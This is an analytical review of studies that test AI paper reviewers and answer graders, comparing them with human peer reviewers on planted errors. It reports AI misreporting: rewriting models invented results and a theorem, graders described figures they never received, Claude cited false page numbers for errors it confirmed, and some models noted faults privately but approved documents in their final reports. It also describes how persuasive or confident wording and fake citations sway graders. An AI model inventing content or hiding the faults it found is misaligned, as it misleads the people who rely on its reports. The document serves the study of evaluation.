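Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had two GPT models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, using four different prompts. Three AI reviewers, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each paper before and after rewriting. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly all 24 combinations of rewriting model, prompt and reviewer. Baumann and colleagues describe the rewrites as cosmetic and conclude that authors can easily game AI reviewers through style.

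However, the experiment did not hold content constant. The rewriting model received the AI review of the original paper, with instructions to fix every weakness, answer the reviewer's questions and add missing comparisons, explanations and citations. It couldn't run new experiments, but it could fix some faults by changing the text alone, such as an unexplained method or a missing discussion of related work.

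The rewriting models also made things up. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores rose by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another gained a theorem with no proof in the original. An AI reviewer that credits an invented experiment makes a serious mistake, but the mistake is accepting a false report, since the experiment would have deserved credit if someone had run it.

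One objection is that rewriting improves quality. The paper acknowledges that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but argues that authors are responsible for text nobody has checked and that the rewritten papers became more alike. These are good reasons to keep such rewrites from influencing decisions, but they don't show that the reviewers were responding to style.

The 0.45 points combine repairs, inventions and style in unknown proportions. Style probably accounts for some of it, because GPT models wrote the new versions and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. But a GPT model may also be better at fixing the faults that a GPT reviewer identifies. Isolating style would require another set of rewrites by a model that hadn't seen the review and could change only the wording.

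Comparisons between different papers are even weaker evidence. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles with longer abstracts, but those articles may have had more to report.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, came much closer to changing only the style. They had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected, and told it to leave the scientific content, length and structure alone. One pair of versions differed in confidence, and the other in features that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English, such as range of vocabulary. Both versions in the second pair were grammatical.

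Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. The results for the confident and cautious versions were:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Difference in average score | Standard deviation between repeated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 0.4 | 0.49 |
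| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 0.2 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 0.8 | 0.85 |

All six preferences are statistically significant. For Claude, Gemma and GLM, the average difference is almost as large as the typical variation between two reviews of an unchanged paper. The average difference is much smaller for GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

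The effect on decisions depends heavily on the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, Claude accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the opposite for 2.8%. Claude's average score was also about 4.5, so a small change in score often changed the decision. Gemma also had a strong preference, but it scored nearly every paper well above 4.5, so its decisions almost never changed.

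Some decisions would have changed anyway. Claude had no significant preference between the native and non-native versions, yet it accepted one and rejected the other for 16% of papers. The difference of about 18 percentage points between 21.0% and 2.8% therefore measures the effect of confidence better than the total number of changed decisions does.

A penalty for hedging explains the results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues better than their own conclusion, that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them.

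A further test on three of the reviewers is consistent with this result. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing emphatic words significantly changed only Claude's scores.

Hedging can change the strength of a claim as well as its style. "The drug may have reduced mortality" is a weaker claim than "the drug reduced mortality", so a reviewer could reasonably consider it a smaller contribution. The published example of the rewrites, which uses the paper's own introduction, has this problem. In the original sentence, papers in different styles also differ in content and quality. In the confident version they "invariably" differ, and in the cautious version they "tend" to. Under the definitions used for planted errors, this difference counts as a changed quantifier.

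The main checks on content were automatic, and some would probably miss a small factual change. One compared numerical representations of the passages and gave every version a similarity of at least 0.997, but a passage with two percentages swapped might score almost as high. A stricter measure of factual consistency gave the confident versions 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. When the researchers removed the hedges and emphatic words, the cautious versions' score rose to 0.935, so the hedges account for part of the gap.

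Both versions described the same experiments and results, but reviews of the confident versions were more positive about methodology and theory as well as presentation. This is the study's best evidence that tone affected the reviewers' judgement of the science, because hedging can make a contribution sound smaller but doesn't make the method worse.

Every reviewer gave the native and non-native versions nearly identical average scores. To check that the test could detect a preference, the researchers told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, compared with 1.3 times under the normal prompt. The similar scores are encouraging for authors writing in a second language, but the test didn't cover papers with mistakes in the English. The scores are also consistent with the tiny average effect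 of Dycke and Gurevych's neutral edits.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confidence, choosing the confident version seven times as often as the cautious one. It also agreed most closely with human reviewers, scoring 0.882 on the study's measure, compared with 0.835 between humans. A conference that chose its AI reviewer by agreement alone would therefore have chosen Sonnet 4.6.

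### Invented citations and inserted fallacies

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) repeated part of CALM, a published set of bias tests, with recent models. Each item is a pair of chatbot answers, one better than the other. The tester alters one answer and checks whether the grader's verdict changes.

The study compares ordinary generative graders with decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. Kev-4B is a small decision model, and the other graders in this table are generative. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

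| Grader | Worse answer gains an invented book citation | Worse answer gets longer | Better answer turns angry | Better answer turns sad | Better answer gains a fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 24% | 1% | 60% | 93% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 6% | 69% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 33% | 3% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 29% | 3% | 86% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 31% | 3% | 91% | 58% | 93% |

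Subramanian counts a changed verdict as a failure in every column except the last, where a change is the right response. Invented citations changed about 30% of every generative grader's verdicts, even with reasoning switched on. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain this, since lengthening the worse answer changed no more than 6% of verdicts.

Four other decision models did somewhat better on the citation test, changing 18% to 28% of their verdicts. They caught 95% to 98% of the fallacies, and the generative graders caught 89% to 97%. Both kinds of model were good at catching fallacies but weak on the citation test.

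A grader may follow an answer's reasoning well enough to catch a fallacy and still believe an invented citation, because it can't open the cited book to check. Giving credit for sources is sensible when the sources exist, but the grader goes wrong when it lets an unverified reference outweigh the difference in quality between the answers. Better reading wouldn't necessarily prevent this error, though a search tool might.

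The columns for tone raise a more serious doubt about whether high detection rates show that the graders followed the logic. GPT-5.6 without reasoning abandoned the better answer 89% of the time when that answer contained a fallacy, but an angry rewrite changed its verdict 91% of the time. For Opus, the figures are 93% and 91%. The graders may switch after almost any change that spoils the better answer. Similarly, harsh grading of harmless edits inflated some detection rates in the FBI study. A fairer control for the fallacies would be sound but unnecessary reasoning of the same length.

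Changes in content probably don't explain the effect of tone. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 compared each rewrite with its original, and for every type in the table, both models approved at least 83% of the rewrites. Counting only the approved rewrites barely changed the results. Whether the effect is a mistake depends on the task. People reasonably prefer a chatbot that isn't angry with them, and a grader can use tone to choose between two correct answers. But the instructions ranked correctness first, and the published rates don't show how often the graders switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

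### Crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one in nine combinations of style, so that the correct answer is more elaborate in some pairs and the wrong one is in others. A grader that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while a grader that judged only correctness would do equally well on both.

Subramanian ran recent graders on 1,350 of these pairs:

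| Grader | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 92.2% | 90.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85.7% | 82.8% | 70.7% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 88.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Kev-4B | 87.6% | 80.9% | 61.6% |
| Jev 1.14 with a reference answer | 89.7% | 90.1% | 89.6% |

All the graders come much closer to judging correctness than to judging style, but GPT-5.6 does about 9 percentage points worse when the wrong answer is elaborate, and Kev-4B does 26 points worse. In another table in the paper, averaged over both orders, the gap is 11 points for GPT-5.6 and 19 for Haiku. The graders were instructed not to reward length or formatting, so a rubric that values detail can't explain the difference.

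A reference answer removed the gap for Jev and also for Kev-4B, because an elaborate style doesn't help a wrong answer to match it.

The published results leave out the reasoning versions of GPT-5.6 and Opus, which may do better. Both got 97.5% right on another test, EvalBiasBench, which has 80 hand-written pairs covering six known biases, including a preference for length. Haiku got 76.2% on that test.

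Results are similar for claim checking. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asked 11 open models to check scientific claims against a table or figure. Paraphrasing a claim or inserting a single word hardly affected their accuracy but shifted the probabilities they assigned in a consistent direction. Style may therefore have a small effect that changes the verdict only when the evidence is nearly balanced. The same effect would be easier to see in a grader that returns a score, because a score can shift without crossing a threshold.

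### Persuasion in wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive language, which should earn no marks in mathematics, raises a solution's score. They took wrong solutions to problems from six benchmarks and added a short persuasive passage, using seven kinds of appeal, without changing the mathematics. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

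The largest average score increase on any benchmark was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader. For GPT-4o, the most resistant model, the largest was 4.2%. Bigger models were not much more resistant, and warning the grader helped only partly.

Many of the effects were tiny, and some were negative. Across the four models reported in most detail, scores rose in 117 of 168 combinations of model, benchmark and appeal, compared with about 84 expected by chance. Two of the seven appeals raised the score in fewer than half of cases. The average increases published for each appeal exclude cases where the score didn't rise, so they overstate the typical effect. A neutral sentence of the same length as the appeal would have been a useful control.

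The starting scores are a bigger problem than the persuasion. Without any persuasive appeal, Qwen 2.5 72B already gave these wrong solutions an average of 2.6 to 3.6 out of 5, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them 3.9 to 4.4. Some partial credit is fair, but missed errors probably raised the scores far more than flattery did.

Newer models also seem harder to persuade. When wrong answers included an unsupported claim that they had been checked, the four generative graders in Subramanian's study reversed between 0.4% and 5.0% of their correct verdicts. A similar note addressed to the grader raised Haiku's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, perhaps because Haiku treated it as a sign of a problem.

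### Which results count as surface matching?

Applying the four conditions gives a mixed picture:

| Result | Did the content stay the same? | Is the feature irrelevant to the mark? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten papers gain 0.45 points (Baumann and colleagues) | No | Only partly | AI reviewers reward revision, including invented content |
| Cautious papers lose points (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) | Mostly, but hedges weaken claims | For method, yes | Probably a real bias, of uncertain size |
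| Native and non-native wording score alike (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) | Yes, on automatic checks | Yes | No bias found |
| Invented citations change verdicts (Subramanian) | Apart from the false source | No, because a real source would count | Misplaced trust |
| Angry or sad wording changes verdicts (Subramanian) | Yes, according to two models | Only if the mark is for correctness | A large bias in some uses |
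| Elaborate wrong answers win more often (Subramanian) | Correctness did | Yes, under the instructions | A real bias, modest in the best graders |
| Persuasion raises scores (Hwang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | A small bias in older models |

Several of these results show that style can mislead a grader, but none shows a grader matching surface form instead of reading the content. On RM-Bench, which comes closest to testing the fourth condition, correctness outweighs style for every grader in the table.

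Neither study of rewritten full papers also planted errors in them, so nobody knows whether a confidently worded paper with a flawed result would outscore a cautiously worded one with a sound result. A tester could find out by planting the same error in the confident and cautious copies that Macharla Vasu and colleagues made.

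## Do graders miss defects because they do not look, cannot tell, or do not report?

One error planted in the sleep study changed the stated difference between the groups from 15 minutes to 25. A grader that doesn't report the error may have written its review without using the altered sentence or the figures behind it. It may have used both but failed to recognise that they conflict. Or it may have recognised the conflict but left it out of the review, or taken no marks off.

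A detection rate counts all of these as misses. Telling them apart takes further experiments on the same error:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The grader didn't use the passage | Ask about the passage directly, with the whole document still in the prompt | It now finds the fault, although its review and notes never mentioned it |
| It didn't recognise the fault | Show it only the conflicting sentences and ask whether both can be true | It accepts both |
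| It left the fault out, or took no marks off | Read its working notes from the ordinary review | The notes mention the fault |

Showing a grader two sentences side by side hints that something is wrong with them, so the tester also needs pairs that agree. A direct question about a passage directs the grader to it but also signals that the tester wants an answer, so a correct reply doesn't fully settle whether the grader had failed to look or failed to report what it saw. A mention of the defect in the grader's notes is good evidence that the grader detected it, but an omission proves little, because a model may not write down everything that affects its output.

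Early results suggested that finding the error was the main difficulty. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could correct them once they knew where the mistakes were. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect and those within one document generally the hardest, with accuracy between 0.6% and 45.6%. This is consistent with models failing to compare the two statements, although the types of contradiction may also differ in difficulty.

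### Taking the passage away

Another way to test whether a grader uses a passage is to remove it and see whether the output changes. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) gives an example in which a model wrote essentially the same review from a paper's title and abstract as from the full text. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), ChatGPT's scores for 58 journal articles correlated about equally well with human scores whether it had the full text or only the abstract, though its scores tended to be higher with the full text.

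These results don't prove that the models ignored the body of the paper. An abstract contains the main claims, which may be enough to predict a human score, and 58 articles are too few to reveal a small difference. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) did find, on 100 papers, that agreement with human reviewers was roughly 0.04 to 0.10 higher with the full text than with abstracts alone, which is a small gain from adding most of the paper.

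*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested what happens when graders cannot look at the whole document at once. It used four long documents, including a contract and a software specification, with four planted contradictions in each. In the contract, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration and another sends disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Either one model read the whole document, or five copies of it read separate sections and their reviews were combined. Every model that could find the contradictions when it read the whole document lost at least two thirds of its detection rate when the document was divided.

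In a follow-up where dividing the document always split each contradiction between two readers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 70 of 80 contradictions when reading alone and 12 of 80 when the document was divided. So it could recognise most of these contradictions, and the division caused most of the misses. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which covered only the first 8,000 characters of each report and could have cut off findings if the combined reports were longer. Still, the result helps explain why reading in passages works well when each reader also gets a summary of the earlier text, as in the system Nguyen and colleagues tested.

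### Alharbi's 165 submissions

Alharbi varied both the instructions and the material, so his study helps separate the causes. He used 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. He sampled 150 of them at random (50 clear accepts, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejects) and took the original versions of the other 15 from the Internet Archive. He planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, after checking that a reviewer could detect each one.

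The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models (anyone can download them) that accept images as well as text. They read each paper with and without its figures and wrote three reviews under every condition, 9,900 in all. One prompt asked for an ordinary review. The other told the model to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and claims about figures with the images. The detection rates were:

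| Reviewer and input | Ordinary prompt | Cross-checking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |
| All reviews | 12.1% | 22.2% |

The cross-checking prompt supplied no facts about the papers, so the models must already have been able to recognise the extra errors they reported with it. Without it, they had either not made the comparison or not reported the result. The prompt affects both steps, because it also tells the model that such discrepancies belong in the review. Alharbi didn't run it on undamaged papers, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the extra detections. The 78% of errors that the models still missed could have any of the three causes, since a model can fail to follow an instruction to compare two numbers.

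Detection rates varied with the type of error. Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims in the text-only papers, and Qwen found 28%. The fault in a typical example, "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", is visible within the sentence. When a number in the abstract or introduction contradicted the results, Pixtral's rate fell to 36% and Qwen's to 1%. Qwen can almost certainly tell that a speed-up of 2.25 times differs from one of 2.5 times, so it probably did not compare the two passages. Showing it only the two sentences would test this.

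Under the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, with or without figures. In the published example, "accuracy improves with depth" becomes "accuracy degrades with depth" while the tables still show the improvement. To notice the conflict, a reader has to work out from a row of numbers whether accuracy rises or falls, so a model could look at the right table and still not recognise the error. The zero rate is also weaker evidence if few of the 145 errors were of this type.

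The odds of finding an error were about 1.5 times as high without the figures as with them, even though the text contained the same evidence in both cases. Adding images can't have removed any knowledge the models needed, so the images probably drew processing away from the text. Pixtral's results support this explanation, because the cross-checking prompt eliminated its gap, but Qwen's gap remained. The images didn't help with errors about the figures either, since neither model reliably checked any of those errors against the figure.

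Adding the figures also raised scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10 for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. Some increase is reasonable, because a paper without its figures is incomplete. But even the text-only scores barely separated weak papers from strong ones. Clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts all averaged between 7.0 and 7.2, while the conference's human reviewers gave them 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. A grader that gives nearly every paper a 7 is unlikely to deduct much for a planted error, even if it recognises the error.

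Adding a second stage, with Qwen as editor, didn't help. Given the reviews and the full paper, Qwen agreed with the conference's decision for 60.6% of the pairs of reviews, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6. Author prestige can't explain the misses, because inventing prestigious or obscure affiliations did not significantly change the scores or the detection rates.

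Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged the detections. Models often find errors more easily when they planted them, which may explain part of its lead over Qwen. Alharbi rechecked 63 of Pixtral-Large's verdicts and agreed with 92%.

These are not the strongest models of 2026. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers after a one-sentence request for a review. The papers and errors differ, so comparing this with Qwen's 1% doesn't measure progress precisely, but current graders can clearly do much better than 1%. Alharbi's results are better evidence of how a grader can fail than of how often the best graders fail.

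### Figures that the grader never received

According to Alharbi's abstract, half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model hadn't received. The review form had a field for criticising figures and tables, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if the figures were missing, but the models often wrote criticism anyway. He doesn't explain how he counted these descriptions. Some may have been paraphrases of captions or passages about the figures, which would make them misleading but not invented.

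Newer models do something similar. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

Four of the models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images, and their written reasoning looked the same as it did with them. A detailed comment about a figure is therefore weak evidence that a grader looked at the figure, and the same may be true of other parts of a paper.

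This also limits what a tester can learn from a grader's working notes. A note such as "I compared the abstract with Table 2" may describe a check the grader never made. Notes are much better evidence when they contain a detail the grader could have got only by making the comparison, such as the two numbers that disagree.

### Page numbers for random text

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a small study, gives an unusually clear example of a grader not looking. For a review of research on urban planning and health, a person copied details from each source into a table, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the table against the sources. When the researchers then planted 39 errors in the entries for ten sources and asked Claude to check again, it found 2 of them.

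Claude confirmed nine of the ten wrong publication dates. When the researchers swapped whole columns or rows, it confirmed the misplaced entries and cited page numbers for them. They also inserted four random pieces of text. Claude identified one as unrelated to the source and confirmed the other three, citing page numbers for two of them.

In another part of the study, Claude extracted citation details from the same ten sources and got every date right with either of two sets of instructions, so an inability to read publication dates can't be the explanation. It handled one source at a time in that task, but for checking it received five sources at once and a long table. The larger load may have kept it from consulting the sources properly. Agreeing with the table may also have been easier, since the entries were already there and mostly looked plausible.

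The prompt for the second check emphasised careful comparison with the sources, so telling a model to look doesn't guarantee that it will. The study tested one model from 2024 on ten sources and didn't repeat the check, so the 5% detection rate is weak evidence about graders in general. The false page numbers are a stronger reason for caution, because a user would normally take a page reference as a sign that someone had checked.

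### Faults that a grader can recognise but does not report

Graders' written output sometimes shows that they found a defect but didn't report it or lower the score. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes named an error in its explanation without lowering the score, and *ProReviewer* describes a system that noted inconsistencies in its log but left them out of the review. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model graders with experts marking students' mathematics, gives two examples in which the grader named the student's main error but still gave too high a mark. Telling that grader to look harder wouldn't help, since it had already found the error and needed stricter marking rules.

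Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, came closest to separating the causes with current models. Their documents were internet standards, which newer standards sometimes replace. The grader had to check an answer that cited a replaced standard as the current one. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some conditions also a line from an official-looking record. For 24 of the faults, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so that the line wrongly listed the old standard as "in force". The first three columns of results show how many of these faults each grader caught:

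| Grader | Both texts, no record | Record: "in force" | Same line, labelled an unverified note | Conflicts reported when the reply format allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Gemini caught 23 of the faults from the texts alone, so it could recognise them. When given a conflicting record, it passed all but one of the answers without reporting a problem. It had either stopped comparing the texts or compared them and relied on the record instead.

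The last column helps decide between these explanations. Shah and colleagues added a reply option for a conflict between the record and the evidence, and Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults. Gemini therefore probably left some faults unreported because it had no suitable way to report them. The other graders rarely used the option, so the reply format doesn't explain most of their misses. The option may also have prompted Gemini to look for conflicts it would otherwise have ignored. Shah and colleagues added it only after seeing the main results.

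Calling the record an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every grader except Gemma, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 10 of 48 standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced, although the record was right about all 48. It had flagged none when the record looked official. GPT-5.5 seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing one against the other.

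Fukui compared five versions of Claude and found that later versions were more willing to report problems. When the document was divided, they missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms on clean copies. Fukui also describes runs in which a model noted a structural fault in its private record but approved the document in its final report. Automatic counts of such runs were too unreliable to show how common they are.

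### A judgement inside the model

A model may also form a judgement that does not appear in its output. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for such judgements inside five open-weight models. They started from the observation that a model can give inconsistent verdicts in different formats. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

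Feldhus and colleagues traced which of a model's internal connections affected a rating from 1 to 5, and then which affected a yes-or-no verdict on the same material. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, contributed to both formats, while others, mainly near the end, contributed to only one. The researchers interpret the shared components as forming the judgement and the rest as turning it into an answer.

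To test this, they recorded the activity of the shared part while the model processed a prompt that deserved five stars. They then inserted that activity into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a negative answer. If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should change to a positive one. The percentages of answers that changed were:

| Model | Are two sentences similar? | Does one sentence follow from another? | Is a chatbot's response good? |
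|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 4% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No result | 4% | 22% |

The explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B very well, but the transfer failed in most other cases. Feldhus and colleagues think the last stage often fails to use a judgement from another format. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean the judgement itself depends on the format. Other experiments in the study favour their explanation, but it is much less certain for the larger models. The last column is especially uncertain for the Gemma and Llama models, which had at most 26 usable pairs each.

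A grader may give an answer with a planted error the same mark as another answer while internally representing one of them as worse. Marks can easily hide such a difference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that graders often gave preferred responses more than 8 out of 10 and rejected responses only slightly less, so ties were frequent. On small sets of preference data, Feldhus and colleagues found that judgements read from inside the model did better than its stated verdicts in four of the five models.

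A tester could use the same method on original and damaged documents that received equal marks. If the grader's internal judgement consistently favoured the originals, the grader would have detected the damage without reporting it. Feldhus and colleagues used short texts such as sentence pairs and restaurant reviews, so their study doesn't show whether this happens with an error deep in a research paper. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which users of GPT-5.5 or Claude don't have.

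### What the remedies show

Alharbi's cross-checking prompt gives indirect evidence of why graders miss defects. It nearly doubled detection without adding any information, so the graders must have been able to recognise some of the errors they originally missed. Not looking is the most likely explanation for the missed numerical contradictions, because for those the prompt specified which comparison to make.

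General encouragement to be careful seems to help less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most of the planted errors in the extraction table as correct, even though it was asked to compare carefully. Fox and colleagues tried taking a vote among several runs and searching automatically for better prompts, but neither made graders much better at telling incomplete clinical notes from complete ones. Their fact-by-fact check probably did better because it made comparisons harder to skip.

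Giving a grader a reference answer tests whether it misses defects because it lacks knowledge. A reference helped GPT-4-Turbo most with false facts, so the model probably missed some of them because it didn't know the correct facts. But a reference may also prompt a check that the grader would otherwise have skipped. Seeing the correct answer also isn't always enough to find a defect. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still had trouble locating the error in a student's solution when they could see the correct solution.

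The studies used different errors and models, so their results can't be combined to show how common each cause is. A tester could get closer by taking errors that one grader had missed and trying three remedies separately on each error: telling the grader to cross-check, giving it the missing facts, and asking it to list every doubt, however small. If the grader caught an error only when given the facts, that would suggest it had lacked the knowledge. Many errors would probably respond to more than one remedy. The tester would also have to try the remedies on undamaged copies to see how many of the new reports were false alarms.

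## How do human reviewers do on the same test?

Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In three experiments at medical journals, they found on average between a quarter and a third of the serious ones. At a machine-learning conference, only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. These reviewers were writing ordinary reviews and hadn't been told to look for planted errors, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of a model told to find every mistake.

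### Three experiments at medical journals

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. A major error invalidated or seriously weakened the conclusions, and the authors could not repair it. The manuscript went to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*.

Also in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They mainly wanted to know whether reviewers did better when they couldn't see the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found.

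Schroter and colleagues ran the largest experiment, also at the *BMJ*, and reported it in 2004 and 2008. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published trials and sent all three to 607 reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

| Experiment | Reviews received | Serious errors planted | Average found |
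|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 of 262 | 10 | 3.4 (34%) |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 of 420 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 of 607 for each paper | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | As above | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | As above | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. On the first of Schroter's papers, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore more skilled or put in more effort than others, and a model that beats the average reviewer may still do worse than a good reviewer.

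### Right verdicts from few errors

Baxt's reviewers mostly reached a sensible verdict despite missing so much. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, only 15 wanted to accept the paper:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Even the reviewers who rejected the paper found fewer than four in ten of its major errors, but one fatal error is enough to justify rejection. A reviewer with an independent 34% chance of finding each of ten errors would find at least one 98% of the time. If the paper contained only one error, the same reviewer would miss it 66% of the time. Verdicts on a manuscript with many errors are therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers miss a single error.

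The link between errors and recommendations also has two possible explanations. Finding errors may have persuaded people to reject the paper, or people who had already decided to reject it may have listed more reasons. Schroter's reviewers showed the same link with biased randomisation, the error they found most often. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

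In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although they found no fewer weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.3 to 1.0, so the difference was borderline significant. Still, it suggests that something other than the weaknesses reviewers found may have affected their recommendations.

None of the three experiments sent the human reviewers an undamaged copy, so we don't know how many would have rejected one or how often they complained about faults that weren't there. Their false-alarm rate is as uncertain as that of many of the AI reviewers.

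### Training helped for a while

Schroter randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught training package, or no training. On the second paper, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, while the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14. Training also raised the share who recommended rejection, from 76% without training to 84% in one trained group and 92% in the other.

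Six months after the training, the benefit had disappeared. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests that repeated sessions or a longer course might make it last. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others, which tested training, feedback and mentoring, and found no overall effect on the quality of reviews, though the trials gave quite different results.

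Even a temporary gain shows that the reviewers could have found more errors than they usually did. A cross-checking prompt had a similar effect on Alharbi's AI reviewers. But a conference can give a model the same prompt with every paper, whereas people forget their training.

### One review in 79

Human reviewers did much worse at the machine-learning conference. According to a one-sentence summary by Kim and colleagues, one of 79 human reviews identified the inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. The result comes from the extended version of a survey of peer-review research by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who is one of Kim's co-authors and has worked on several of the tests of AI reviewers.

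If the 79 reviews were independent, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from almost zero to about 7%, far below the rates at the medical journals. But all 79 reviews involved the same flaw, so the low rate may mean that this flaw was unusually hard to see, not that machine-learning researchers are worse reviewers than doctors.

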